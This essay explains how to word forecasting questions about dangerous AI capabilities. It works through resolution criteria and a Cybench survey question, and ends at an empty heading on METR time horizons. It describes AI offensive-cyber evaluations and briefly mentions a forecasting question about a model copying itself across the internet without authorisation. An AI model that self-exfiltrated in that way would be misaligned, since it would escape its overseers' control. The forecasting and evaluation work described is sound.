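# Wording forecasting questions about dangerous AI capabilities: test scores, developer disclosures and real-world events

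## What a question about dangerous capability can resolve on

Forecasting questions about dangerous AI capabilities ask whether, or by what date, AI systems will be able to do serious harm, such as by helping someone make a biological weapon, breaking into computer networks, or carrying out long tasks unsupervised. Online platforms put these questions to the public, and research groups put them to panels of experts and experienced forecasters. Participants answer with a probability or, if the question is about a quantity, a range of values. The forecasts are meant to give governments and AI developers some warning.

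Unlike an opinion, a forecast is scored. On Metaculus, a large forecasting platform, people enter probabilities and the site combines them into a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. When the outcome becomes known, the question "resolves" and the forecasters receive their scores. One common scoring rule, the Brier score, is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, counting YES as 1 and NO as 0. Lower scores are better, so a forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the answer is YES and 0.64 if it is NO. Scoring requires somebody to establish which outcome happened, and for dangerous AI that is often the hard part.

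### The parts of a question

A forecasting question consists of a claim, a date, resolution criteria and a resolver. The claim is the sentence that forecasters assign a probability to, and it is usually also the title. The resolution criteria are the written rule for which observation resolves the question to YES, NO or a number. The resolver is the person or body that applies that rule.

Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* distinguish the day a question opens, the day forecasting closes and the day the platform expects an answer. The last of these is often a non-binding guess, so the text of the question must state the actual deadline. Metaculus decides every final resolution at its sole discretion, and its guidelines forbid question writers from reserving that power for themselves.

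Much of the guidelines' advice concerns what can go wrong between writing a question and its deadline. Question writers should name a source that will still be available, provide a fallback in case it stops publishing, and work through borderline cases in advance. Metaculus also rejects questions that would take its staff more than about 15 minutes to resolve, unless the subject is important enough. That is enough time to look up a test score, but far too little to work out whether an AI system contributed to an outbreak.

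If nobody can settle a question under its own wording, the platform annuls it or declares it ambiguous, and does not score forecasts on it. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) put the historical rate of such questions on Metaculus at about 8%. They also built a system that wrote 1,499 questions, and had an expert forecaster resolve 100 of them by hand. Three needed annulling because data were missing. A US government shutdown had stopped the collection of one figure, and the sources allowed by the other two questions did not publish the required number.

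Vague wording can make a question as hard to resolve as missing data can. Rethink Priorities' *Types of specification problems in forecasting* recounts a 2016 bet between Michael Dickens and Buck Shlegeris on whether, by the end of 2021, a restaurant would regularly sell a dish made mainly of cultured animal product for under $100. Although the bet was about something as concrete as a restaurant dish, it was unclear as the deadline approached what counted as "regularly" or as a "restaurant". An arbiter had to define the terms more precisely before ruling.

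"AI becomes dangerous in biology" is too vague to resolve a question on, because two forecasters could agree on every fact of the coming year and still disagree about whether it had happened. It fails the clairvoyance test, which Metaculus recommends and credits to the psychologist Philip Tetlock. A question passes if a genuine clairvoyant who looked into the future could say definitively whether its criteria had come true. Metaculus gives "Will an AI exhibit a goal not supplied by its human creators?" as an example of a question that has trouble passing. The biology claim leaves open whether the AI has to be dangerous in the hands of a virologist or a teenager, and what the danger is measured against, given that a library and a search engine already help a little. It also leaves open whether AI becomes dangerous when a company finishes training the model, when someone demonstrates what it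 can do, or when someone dies.

Unclear definitions are a general problem in this field. Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, reports that a fellow forecaster, Misha Yagudin, could recall at least five different working definitions of "human-level AGI". An author can let forecasters talk about slightly different things or put a great deal of effort into definitions, and Sempere likes neither option. *AI safety forecasting questions*, a related list commissioned by the funder Open Philanthropy, sorts its entries by whether anyone could resolve them. It rates as fit for a tournament a question about how much computation per dollar Nvidia's best chip will offer. It tags as possibly unresolvable a question about how likely the first model trained with ten times GPT-4's computing power is to send unauthorised copies of itself across the internet.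 For many of the awkward cases, the list proposes a "resolution council", a panel that would give its best judgment when no published source exists. This makes a question resolvable, but it moves the vagueness from the criteria to the panel's judgment, which forecasters then have to predict.

### Three anchors for one worry

The alternative is to tie the worry to something that a stranger could check. Suppose the worry is that an AI system will let a person without training produce a dangerous pathogen, and suppose the deadline is the end of 2027. Here are three wordings, all invented:

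- Will any AI system score at least 80% on virology test T, in a result published before 1 January 2028?
- Will any AI developer state, in a document published before 1 January 2028, that one of its models can substantially help a novice make a biological weapon?
- Will any national government announce, before 1 January 2028, that a person used an AI system to produce the pathogen behind an outbreak?

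A benchmark-anchored question resolves on a score on a named test suite, which the resolver compares with a threshold. Several real questions about cyberattack use Cybench, a set of hacking exercises. A disclosure-anchored question resolves on what a developer reports about its own model, so the resolver has to judge whether the developer's wording is strong enough. An event-anchored question resolves on something that happens in the world, so the resolver waits for news. Some questions resolve instead on an uplift trial, an experiment that compares people who have AI access with people who don't.

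Questions about real-world events come closest to what people fear, which also makes them the most awkward to ask. Metaculus tells question writers to avoid questions that would give somebody a motive to commit a harmful act to change the answer, with exceptions where the public interest is clear. It is also wary of questions whose forecasts could cause or prevent the event. Sempere describes this second problem as a form of the prevention paradox, in which a high forecast prompts precautions, the precautions work, and the forecast then looks wrong. Asking for the probability if nobody takes precautions would avoid this, but the question could not resolve once somebody took them. Questions about the gravest events also resolve YES only when it is too late for the answer to be useful.

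### Two tests of an indicator

All three wordings are stand-ins, and there is a compact way of stating what makes a stand-in good. It appears in a series of forum posts by Terraform and Goldhaber, in *AI Forecasting Infrastructure*, which includes a database of 76 AI questions and a discussion, from September 2019, of how such questions fail. (Terraform is a username; the glossary that opens the series, Lagerros and Goldhaber's *Dictionary* (2019), carries the names of Jacob Lagerros and Ben Goldhaber.) They take the tests from Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who works on AI governance. Let E be the important event, or its near occurrence, and let Y be the question resolving YES. Then both of these should be close to 1:

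P(Y | E), the probability of a YES given that the important event occurs;

P(not Y | not E), the probability of a NO given that it does not.

A question misses real dangers if it fails the first test and raises false alarms if it fails the second. Dafoe gives two examples of how an indicator can go wrong. Somebody can "game" it by reaching the target while the important event is still far off, or it can depend on irrelevant factors, such as whether the target happens to gain symbolic importance for researchers.

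Terraform and Goldhaber use the term "trivial pathways" for a family of failures in which most of the uncertainty about a question's outcome comes from a cause unrelated to the one its author had in mind. Their example asks when an AI system will play the video game Angry Birds better than any human without hard-coded knowledge. The question is meant to track how fast machines are getting better at reasoning about physical objects. But few researchers cared about the yearly Angry Birds competition, and results in it had even declined, so the forecast depended on whether anybody with money and competence would bother. Similarly, someone who predicted in 2000 that by 2020 a program could reach superhuman Othello purely by playing against itself was very plausibly right about the technology but, on a strict reading, wrong about the outcome, because nobody had bothered to build the program.

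Each wording of the biology question allows it to resolve for reasons that have little to do with what models can do. Evaluators may lose interest in test T and stop running it on new models. A developer's lawyers may decide what the company says about weapons, regardless of what its scientists have found. And an outbreak requires a person who wants to cause one, however capable models are.

The same posts separately discuss questions that resolve YES on a technicality. Their example asked about an incident causing loss of life in the South China Sea, and a battleship accidentally running over a fishing boat would have satisfied it. The event wording above has this weakness if a government's announcement concerns a trained microbiologist who used a chatbot for a trivial step. The benchmark wording has the same weakness if the test questions have leaked into a model's training data, because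 the model can then get the score without having the skill. *AI safety forecasting questions* raises this concern about GPT-4.

### The same belief in three forecasts

It helps to write each wording as a chain of conditions that must all hold before the deadline. For the benchmark question, the capability must exist, somebody must run the test on the model that has it, the result must come out in time, and the score must clear the threshold:

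P(YES) = P(capability) × P(test run) × P(published in time) × P(threshold met)

For the disclosure question the chain is shorter. The capability must exist, the developer must declare it, and the declaration must appear in time. For the event question it is longer:

P(YES) = P(capability) × P(access) × P(attempt) × P(success) × P(detected and reported in time)

Each factor after the first is conditional on the ones before it. For example, "Attempt" is the probability that at least one person tries, given that the capability exists and people with bad intentions can access it.

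Suppose a forecaster is 80% sure that the capability will exist by the deadline. This example uses invented numbers and leaves out false positives, so every question resolves NO if the capability does not exist.

| Wording | Links after the 80% for capability | Forecast of YES | P(YES) if the capability exists | Belief in the capability after a NO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | test run 0.9, published in time 0.9, threshold met 0.95 | 62% | 77% | 48% |
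| Disclosure | developer declares it 0.7, in time 0.9 | 50% | 63% | 60% |
| Event | access 0.5, attempt 0.3, success 0.3, detected and reported in time 0.8 | 3% | 4% | 79% |

The same belief about AI has produced forecasts of 62%, 50% and 3%, so the 3% does not mean that the forecaster thinks the models are harmless.

The last column comes from Bayes' rule. For the benchmark, the probability that the capability exists and the question still resolves NO is 0.8 × 0.23, or 0.184. The total probability of a NO is 0.38. Dividing 0.184 by 0.38 gives 48%, so a NO should lower the forecaster's confidence that the capability exists from 80% to 48%. A NO on the event question lowers it only to 79%, because a year without an attack is almost no evidence about what the models can do.

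The event forecast also depends only weakly on how likely the forecaster thinks the capability is. If she became certain of the capability, her forecast would rise only from 3% to 3.6%. If she instead became certain that somebody would make an attempt, it would rise to nearly 10%. A second forecaster might give the capability only a 20% chance but consider access (0.8) and an attempt (0.6) more likely, and success somewhat more likely (0.4). With the same 0.8 for detection and reporting, she would also forecast 3%. Their forecasts on the platform would be indistinguishable, even though the first forecaster considers the capability four times as likely as the second does.

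These chains simplify reality. Their links can depend on common causes. For example, a model that far exceeds the threshold would raise the chance of success and perhaps tempt more people to try. The chain may also leave out some routes to a YES. A forecaster who multiplies five modest-looking probabilities should check whether each one accounts for every actor and every model before the deadline.

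So far E has been the capability, and the event wording does very badly on the first of Dafoe's tests, with P(Y | E) at 4%. If the reader cares about harm instead, E can be a successful attack, which in the example has a probability of 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 3.6%. The event question then does very well on both tests. It resolves YES in 80% of cases where an attack succeeds and, setting aside false positives, never resolves YES when none does. The benchmark question resolves YES in 77% of cases where an attack succeeds, provided that testing and attacks are independent once the capability exists. But it does much worse on the second test, because it also resolves YES in about 61% of cases where no attack succeeds. That puts P(not Y | not E) at 0.39, compared with 1 when E was the capability.

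## The best Cybench score by the end of 2025

In the invented virology question, the resolver only had to compare a published score with a threshold. When a real question is about a benchmark score, people may also disagree about which tasks belong to the test and how many tries a model gets. One well-documented example is a question about the best score on the hacking benchmark Cybench by 31 December 2025.

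The question comes from a survey by the website AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025, *AI 2025 Forecasts*). The survey was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 and had 421 respondents after the organisers filtered the data. Respondents could skip any question. Five questions asked for the best score on a named benchmark at the end of 2025. The others covered OpenAI's own risk ratings, AI companies' revenue and public concern about AI.

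Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, analysed the results with the organisers. AI Digest had found most respondents through its newsletter and posts on X. About 73% claimed professional or academic experience in AI, mostly five years or less. Half expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The respondents underestimated progress on Cybench by 20 percentage points, although such a group might be expected to overestimate it.

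### Forty tasks and a rule for counting them

In a capture-the-flag competition, teams break into deliberately vulnerable programs to retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag, which proves they succeeded. Zhang and colleagues' *Cybench* (2024) collects 40 such tasks from four competitions. The fastest human team's time ranged from 2 minutes on the easiest task to nearly 25 hours on the hardest. One task involves extracting malware from recorded network traffic, then decompiling and decrypting it. Anthropic's *Building AI for cyber defenders* (2025) estimates that this would take a skilled person at least an hour, while the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 took 38 minutes.

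The survey gave human performance as 100% because at least one professional-level team had solved each task. This figure combines the best results of many teams, and no single team achieved it.

Cybench can be run with guidance, which splits each task into subtasks that act as checkpoints. The survey question used the unguided setting, in which the model has to find the flag without these subtasks.

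AI Digest's question included a successor clause in case the benchmark changed. If Cybench's maintainers swapped in newer challenges, the question would still resolve on the 40 tasks published in August 2024. This kept the tasks the same for the year, but it also ruled out using harder ones if models caught up with the original set.

The rules on which systems count appear in a copy of the question on the prediction market Manifold, *What will be the best score on Cybench by December 31st 2025?*. Tools and supporting software were allowed if they gave the AI no systematic unfair advantage over the human teams. Computing costs could not exceed the wages of a person doing the same task equally well. A system could have up to ten attempts at each task, since competitions generally let teams submit more than once. The survey describes that limit as a judgement call. For SWE-bench Verified, a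 programming benchmark in the same survey, only one attempt was allowed, because engineers fixing real software can't check their work against the benchmark's hidden tests.

The question also had a contamination clause, under which the resolver would adjust or disqualify a score if there was evidence that training on the tasks had substantially raised it. The clause did not specify who would look for such evidence or how large an adjustment should be. Contamination was a reasonable worry because the tasks come from public competitions, and Cybench itself had been public for about nine months by May 2025, when the training data of the eventual top scorer, Claude Opus 4.5, ends.

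### Why the forecasts were too low

The survey listed the best score so far as 35%, by the newer version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The US AI Safety Institute had measured 45% for OpenAI's o1 in a joint evaluation (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). The evaluation took place before o1's release, which NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* dates to 5 December, so the higher score existed within a week of the survey's opening. Binksmith and colleagues did not know about it while the survey was running.

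The median forecast was 62%, and AI Digest resolved the question at 82%. The out-of-date baseline may explain part of the gap. The median forecast was 27 points above that baseline, and the same rise from 45% would have given 72%, halving the error. But it is not known whether respondents made their forecasts by adding an expected rise to the baseline.

Only a few dozen respondents explained their forecasts, and Epoch AI identifies two likely causes from what they wrote. Some noted that the benchmark looked hard but did not extrapolate existing trends. Many also expected developers not to report high scores, arguing that a high score on a hacking test would suggest that a model was good at cyberattacks and would invite scrutiny. For SWE-bench Verified, some respondents made the opposite argument, that companies optimise for a test they like to advertise. The median forecast for that benchmark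 was 88%, and the result was 81%.

The question asked for the best score by any system, so one company withholding its score made little difference. If four developers had models of similar strength and each independently had an even chance of publishing a score, the chance that at least one would publish was 94%. The argument about secrecy did have some basis, since by May 2025 nobody had published a Cybench score for OpenAI's o3. OpenAI instead reported results on its own capture-the-flag suite, where its Deep Research system scored 70% on the professional-level tasks and o1 had scored 23%.

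In October 2025 Anthropic prominently announced that Sonnet 4.5 had solved 76.5% of the Cybench tasks it ran when given ten attempts at each, double the rate of a model from February. The company presented the result as good news for defenders, who also need to find vulnerabilities, and said it had assigned researchers to improve those skills. It also had less to lose from a high score than the respondents supposed. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it will apply as its models become more capable, has no formal threshold for cyber capabilities, so a high Cybench score did not oblige it to do anything under the policy.

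Smaller groups of forecasters came closer. On Metaculus' question of the same title (2024), eight people had a combined median of 70%, with an upper quartile of 80%. Metaculus later showed an estimate of 82.6% from nine forecasters, who may by then have seen some of the year's scores. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the project's staff also forecast Cybench particularly well compared with other respondents. These groups are too small to provide strong evidence that one platform or group forecasts better than another.

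### How many tasks is 82%?

Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, had the best score. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who came third in the survey, gives the result as 32 of 39 tasks in a footnote to her review of her forecasts on the blog Planned Obsolescence. The original source, Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), reports an average success rate of 0.82 on single attempts and notes that Anthropic left out one of the 40 tasks because of infrastructure and timing constraints. Thirty-two divided by 39 is 0.82, but an average over repeated attempts is not quite a count of solved tasks, because a model can reach the same average by solving some tasks every time and others only occasionally.

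So AI Digest had specified 40 tasks for the question but resolved it on a score from 39. The missing task matters little here, because the score on all 40 would be 80% if Opus 4.5 always failed it and 82% if it always succeeded.

Anthropic's other results are less certain, because the number of tasks keeps changing. The company ran 37 tasks for Sonnet 4.5 in October 2025 and 39 for Opus 4.5 in November. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026), published in February, reports 37, and Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (2026), published in April, reports 35. The last column of the table shows the range of possible scores on the full benchmark, from failing every missing task to solving all of them.

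| Model and date of report | Tasks run | Attempts per task that count | Reported score | Possible score on all 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5, October 2025 | 37 | best of 10 | 76.5% | 71–78% |
| Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 39 | 1 (average) | 82% | 80–82% |
| Opus 4.5, February 2026 | 37 | 1 (average) | 79% | 73–81% |
| Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 37 | 1 (average) | 93% | 86–94% |
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 35 | 1 (average) | 100% | 87.5–100% |

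Opus 4.5 appears twice, with a score three points lower the second time. Removing two more tasks can't explain the difference, because that would have lowered the model's average only to 0.81 even if it had solved both on every attempt. Anthropic must have changed something else, perhaps by rerunning the model, regrading it or using a different selection of tasks.

The grader did turn out to have marked some successful submissions as wrong. Anthropic reports this in the Mythos Preview card and warns that its Cybench numbers may therefore not match earlier ones. Such errors can only lower a score, so the 82% may have been an underestimate.

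A few points either way hardly mattered for the survey, which scored forecasts on a continuous scale, but they could decide who got paid on Manifold, where traders bet on ranges. A score of 82% falls in the answer "75% to 85% (30-34 tasks)". If grading corrections had raised Opus 4.5's score to 89%, or 35 to 36 of 40 tasks, the next answer up would have won. If someone had taken the 79% from 37 tasks and counted the three missing tasks as failures, the total would have been 29 tasks, which falls in the answer below.

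One trader on Manifold faced this problem when the Sonnet 4.5 score came out. The trader commented that Anthropic had skipped three tasks because of infrastructure, not difficulty, so the expected number of solved tasks was clearly at least 30. This was a sensible estimate, but the question was about the percentage of the original 40 tasks that a system had actually solved, and Sonnet 4.5 had not been run on the three skipped tasks.

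The number of attempts could matter even more. If a model solves a task with probability p on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model that solves a task one time in five therefore has an 89% chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts. For Sonnet 4.5, moving from one attempt to ten raised the reported score from about 60% to 76.5%. The question's rules allowed ten attempts, but the 82% for Opus 4.5 is a single-attempt average. Its best score under those rules was probably higher, possibly by enough to change the winning answer on Manifold.

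A resolver who relied on the benchmark's official leaderboard would have reached a much lower result. TakeoverBench's *Cyber-offense*, a page that copies the leaderboard, lists Sonnet 4.5 first with 55% and has no entry for Opus 4.5. It also notes that six months had passed without an update. The leaderboard's percentages fit scores out of 40, so it arguably matched the question's wording better than Anthropic's subsets did. Resolving at 55% would have turned the survey's 20-point underestimate into a 7-point overestimate. It would also have made "50% to 60%" the correct answer in a version of the market that Manifold ended in February 2025, where traders gave that answer 9%, the lowest of any. A separate leaderboard, Princeton HAL, at one point listed o3-mini first with 25%.

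On Manifold, a sentence naming AI Digest as the source prevented a dispute. For the survey, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project was in charge of resolution decisions, so he stayed anonymous on the leaderboard of forecasters. Using the 82% was reasonable because it was a published figure for nearly the whole benchmark and the Cybench leaderboard was plainly out of date. Forecasters were also too cautious under every reading except the Cybench leaderboard's. But someone still had to decide which figure to use, even though the question looked as if anyone could resolve it by reading off a number.

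### After the maximum

Cybench was useful for tracking progress for about a year and a half. In February 2026, Opus 4.6 averaged 93% on single attempts and solved all 37 tasks it was tested on when given 30 attempts at each. Anthropic declared the benchmark saturated. Two months later, Mythos Preview solved each of its 35 tasks on all ten attempts, and Anthropic wrote that Cybench was "no longer sufficiently informative of current frontier model capabilities".

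Saturation did not affect the survey question, which had already closed, but it would have made a question with a later deadline less useful. Suppose someone had asked in December 2024 whether any AI system would score at least 90% on the original 40 tasks by the end of 2026. When the best known score was 35% or 45%, the answer was uncertain and depended on how fast models would improve. By April 2026 it was no longer in serious doubt, so new forecasts would have provided almost no information about AI.

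A strict resolver might still have been unable to answer YES, because a perfect score on 35 tasks guarantees only 87.5% on the full 40. Somebody would have to get the five missing tasks working, and there is little reason to spend engineers' time on a saturated test. Anthropic was already considering whether to keep reporting capture-the-flag results. Forecasters on such a question would be predicting whether a company will repair an old test.

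Near the maximum score, the remaining failures may also reflect flaws in the test. The 7% that Opus 4.6 missed on single attempts equals two to three tasks' worth of failures, which a couple of broken tasks or a grader that rejects correct flags could produce. Whether a model reaches 95% or 98% would then depend largely on the quality of the test. Allowing more attempts doesn't solve this, since a model can't pass a task whose grader is wrong every time.

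Most importantly for anyone using the score as a warning, models kept getting more dangerous after it stopped rising. Opus 4.6 with 30 attempts and Mythos Preview with one both score 100%, but Anthropic considered Mythos Preview's hacking skills so much stronger that it gave access only to selected partners, for defensive work. When Opus 4.5 scored 82%, Anthropic judged that it did not have catastrophically risky cyber capabilities. Neither 82% nor 100% marks the point at which a model becomes a serious help to an attacker.

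### The replacements

Anthropic had also built its own capture-the-flag challenges with outside experts, meant to be much harder than public ones and closer to real attacks, but these soon became too easy as well. Opus 4.5 was the first Claude model to solve, without assistance, one of the network challenges, in which the attacker has to move between several machines. Its successor solved all five network challenges that Anthropic ran, all 13 web challenges and 16 of the 18 cryptography challenges. GPT-5.5 had similarly reached 96.3% on OpenAI's professional-level suite by June 2026, with 12 attempts per task, according to Doroshenko (2026) in *AI Benchmark Digest*.

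CyberGym, a public benchmark, uses real software instead of competition puzzles. In its main test, a model receives a general description of a known vulnerability in an open-source project and must reproduce it. There are 1,507 tasks, so a few broken ones hardly affect the overall score. In October 2025, Sonnet 4.5 scored 28.9% under the public leaderboard's spending limit of $2 per vulnerability. With 30 attempts, at about $45 per task, it reached 66.7%. Opus 4.6 scored about the same on a single attempt in February 2026, and Mythos Preview reached 83% in April.

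Anthropic had listed CyberGym among its saturated tests when Opus 4.6 scored 66%. That was premature if saturation means that the best models no longer get clearly different scores, since the next model gained another 17 points. Still, by April 2026 only 17 points were left to gain. A question on CyberGym also needs a budget clause as much as a question on Cybench needed a rule about attempts, because the same model scored 28.9% or 66.7% depending on its testers' budget.

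Anthropic then built a test from vulnerabilities in the web browser Firefox 147 that Mozilla has since fixed. A model receives 50 categories of crashes and has to turn one into an attack that runs its own code. Opus 4.6 had managed this only twice in several hundred attempts in earlier work, whereas Mythos Preview did it very reliably. Almost every successful run relied on the same two bugs, so the test is narrower than its 250 trials suggest. The setup also omits the browser's process sandbox and some of its other defences, which a real attacker would have to get past.

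Cyber ranges are closer to an actual intrusion. They are simulated networks in which the attacker must chain together many steps across machines to reach a goal such as stealing data. Outside testers reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete one of their private ranges, a corporate network attack they estimated would take an expert more than ten hours. They concluded that it could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks on its own. But the ranges had no active defenders, and the model failed on another that simulated industrial equipment. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete one of the UK AI Security Institute's multi-step simulations.

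Models had made less progress on the institute's Cooling Tower range, a seven-step attack on an industrial control network. In Doroshenko's June 2026 listing, the leading model, Opus 4.6, completed an average of 0.1 steps with a budget of 10 million tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes) and 1.4 steps with 100 million. Only five models had a result at the larger budget. A question on Cooling Tower would have left plenty of room for scores to rise, but the answer would have depended on which models the institute chose to test and whether it published the results.

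## Time horizons and capability indices in 2026

The Cybench question used a fixed set of 40 tasks, and models had solved practically all of them within about a year and a half. Two other measures can last longer because their makers keep adding harder material. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, publishes time horizons, which express a model's ability as the length of task it can complete. Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. AI Digest created its survey for 2026 with help from the AI Futures Project. The survey closed on 25 January and included a question on each measure, so respondents had to forecast AI progress on scales that might change before the end of the year.

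### How METR computes a time horizon

To calculate a time horizon, METR first hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and times them on its tasks. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, or an estimate if METR has no reliable times. Because the contractors start without prior context, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* likens a two-hour task to what a new hire or freelancer could finish in two hours. Task length does not measure how long the AI works, which is usually several times less.

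Each model then attempts every task several times, and METR fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the human time t:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

This is an S-shaped logistic curve when plotted against the logarithm of task length. The number h is the 50% time horizon, because a task with t = h gives 1/(1 + 1), and β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). For example, if a hypothetical model has an h of two hours, its 80% horizon is 30 minutes when β is 1 and seven and a half minutes when β is 0.5. A question about "the time horizon" is therefore ambiguous unless it states the percentage.

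A model's success rate can vary widely between tasks whose length is close to its 50% time horizon. When METR estimated GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, the model succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### Too few tasks that models fail

Estimating h requires tasks that the model often fails. Early in 2026, METR's suite had 228 tasks. Of these, 31 would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had human times for only five of them. None was longer than 30 hours. If a model solved every task on every attempt, this formula would give no finite horizon, because raising h would always improve the fit.

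Claude Opus 4.6 came close enough to this that the estimate became very imprecise. METR put its 50% horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who by then worked at METR, counted 19 software engineering tasks estimated to take more than eight hours, of which Opus 4.6 had solved 14 at least some of the time.

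Because so little data constrains the curve at the long end, results on shorter tasks or on a few individual tasks can change the estimated horizon by hours. In a March 2026 analysis, a researcher at METR replaced Opus 4.6's results on tasks shorter than 15 minutes with perfect ones, and this improvement lowered its 50% horizon from 12 hours to 9. The model had failed a few of these easy tasks, and fitting those failures required a gentler slope, which moved the 50% crossing to longer tasks. Excluding publicly available tasks had an even larger effect, cutting the horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because of a few tasks in the RE-Bench benchmark.

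RE-Bench is METR's set of seven open-ended machine-learning problems. A model receives working code and has to improve it, for example by making it run faster. The starting code scores 0 and a strong reference solution scores 1, so a model that beats the reference scores above 1. AI Digest asked about the best RE-Bench score in its 2025 survey and resolved the question at 1.13, using five of the seven tasks. Each Cybench task counts for at most one, which limits how much missing tasks could change that benchmark's result, but RE-Bench scores have no such cap. Two zeros on the missing RE-Bench tasks would have lowered the average to 0.81, and two scores of 1.5 would have raised it to 1.24. Daniel Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, who ranked 41st and 16th of 413 in the survey overall, did worst on this question because they expected faster progress.

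METR's corrections can also change a question's answer. On 3 March 2026 it fixed a curve-fitting mistake that had inflated recent models' 50% horizons, and some fell by up to 20%. It had published Opus 4.6's result on 20 February, so a question with a deadline at the end of February would have resolved on a figure that METR lowered a few days later. Question writers therefore need to specify whether later corrections count.

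The measurements of how long tasks take humans are also uncertain. The March analysis found that 80% of individual attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of estimates within a factor of four. Because of this noise, the lengths of the tasks listed as longest are likely to be overestimates. Correcting for this might reduce Opus 4.6's horizon by 25% to 40%, though the author was very unsure of the size.

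Doubling times, the time the best horizon takes to double, avoid part of this problem. If METR had overestimated every human time by the same factor, every horizon would be too long by that factor, but the doubling time would be the same. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked the human times in several ways and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% each time. One kind of systematic error, however, could change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

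Changing the set of tasks can change a model's measured time horizon. When METR went from 170 tasks to 228, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, although neither model had changed. The doubling time since 2024 shortened from 109 days to 89. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) gives a reason to expect such shifts. Its re-analysis found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold increases. The measured pace of progress therefore depends partly on which range of task lengths the models are moving through.

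### Scoring "at least 16 hours"

On 8 May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its time-horizon results. METR reported a 50% time horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, and posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

Suppose a question asks whether METR will report a 50% horizon of at least 24 hours by the end of the year, and the highest result at the deadline is "at least 16 hours", with an interval starting at 8.5 hours. That result is compatible with a horizon of 17 hours or 50, and the true figure could also be below 16. If the threshold were 12 hours, the question would have to say whether METR's headline figure or the whole interval must clear it, because the answer would be YES under the first rule and NO under the second.

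The simplest rule for the 24-hour threshold is to resolve YES only if there is a published estimate or lower bound of 24 hours or more, and NO otherwise. But this turns the question into a forecast of whether METR will finish writing longer tasks in time. Annulling the question seems fairer, but over many questions it would bias scores in favour of people who doubted rapid progress. METR runs out of tasks when models are strong, so annulment would remove the cases in which people who expected rapid progress were most likely to be right.

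A better rule would leave time for a proper measurement, for example by counting any estimate that METR publishes within six months after the deadline for a model released before the deadline. AI Digest's 2026 survey has a looser version, under which the resolver may include a model released in 2026 but evaluated after the year's end. The extra time would also allow for ordinary delays. METR needs at least one to two weeks to evaluate a model, doesn't promise to cover every release, and in May still had no horizon estimate for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7.

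If no better measurement comes, a forecast given as a range of values can still be scored using the lower bound. The resolver takes the probability that the forecaster gave to 16 hours or more and scores it as a forecast on a yes/no question that resolved YES. For example, Cotra's January forecast on Planned Obsolescence gave a median of 24 hours and a 20th percentile of 15 hours for the longest 50% horizon reported by the end of 2026. Interpolating between those gives about a 76% chance of 16 hours or more, for a Brier score of 0.06. A forecaster who gave that range only 30% would have scored 0.49.

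Treating the result as exactly 16 hours would be a mistake, because it would reward a forecast of 16 over one of 40 when the true value might be 40. But scoring only the bound doesn't test how forecasters distributed probability above 16 hours. A forecaster who put the same 76% above 16 hours as Cotra, but had a median of 200, would score exactly as well as she did. Cotra had already described her 80th percentile as too long for METR to bound accurately, though "probably around 40 hours in 'reality'".

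Whether an imprecise estimate can resolve a forecasting question depends on the question's threshold. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* applies the method to problems that a model must answer without writing out its reasoning, and this suite too is close to saturation. The paper estimates a time horizon between 8 minutes and an hour. The researchers' earlier median forecast was that such horizons could exceed 7 minutes by 2028, and the whole range is already above that. They also expected horizons to reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade, but 30 minutes falls within the range, so the result doesn't show whether the model has reached it.

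Lower bounds cause more trouble in a question about doubling times, because fitting a trend line requires a number for every model. If the record rises from 5 hours to "at least 16 hours" in five months, entering 16 gives a doubling time of 3.0 months, but a true value of 40 hours would give 1.7 months. A resolver who enters the bound will therefore make progress look slower than it was.

### Token budgets and checkpoints

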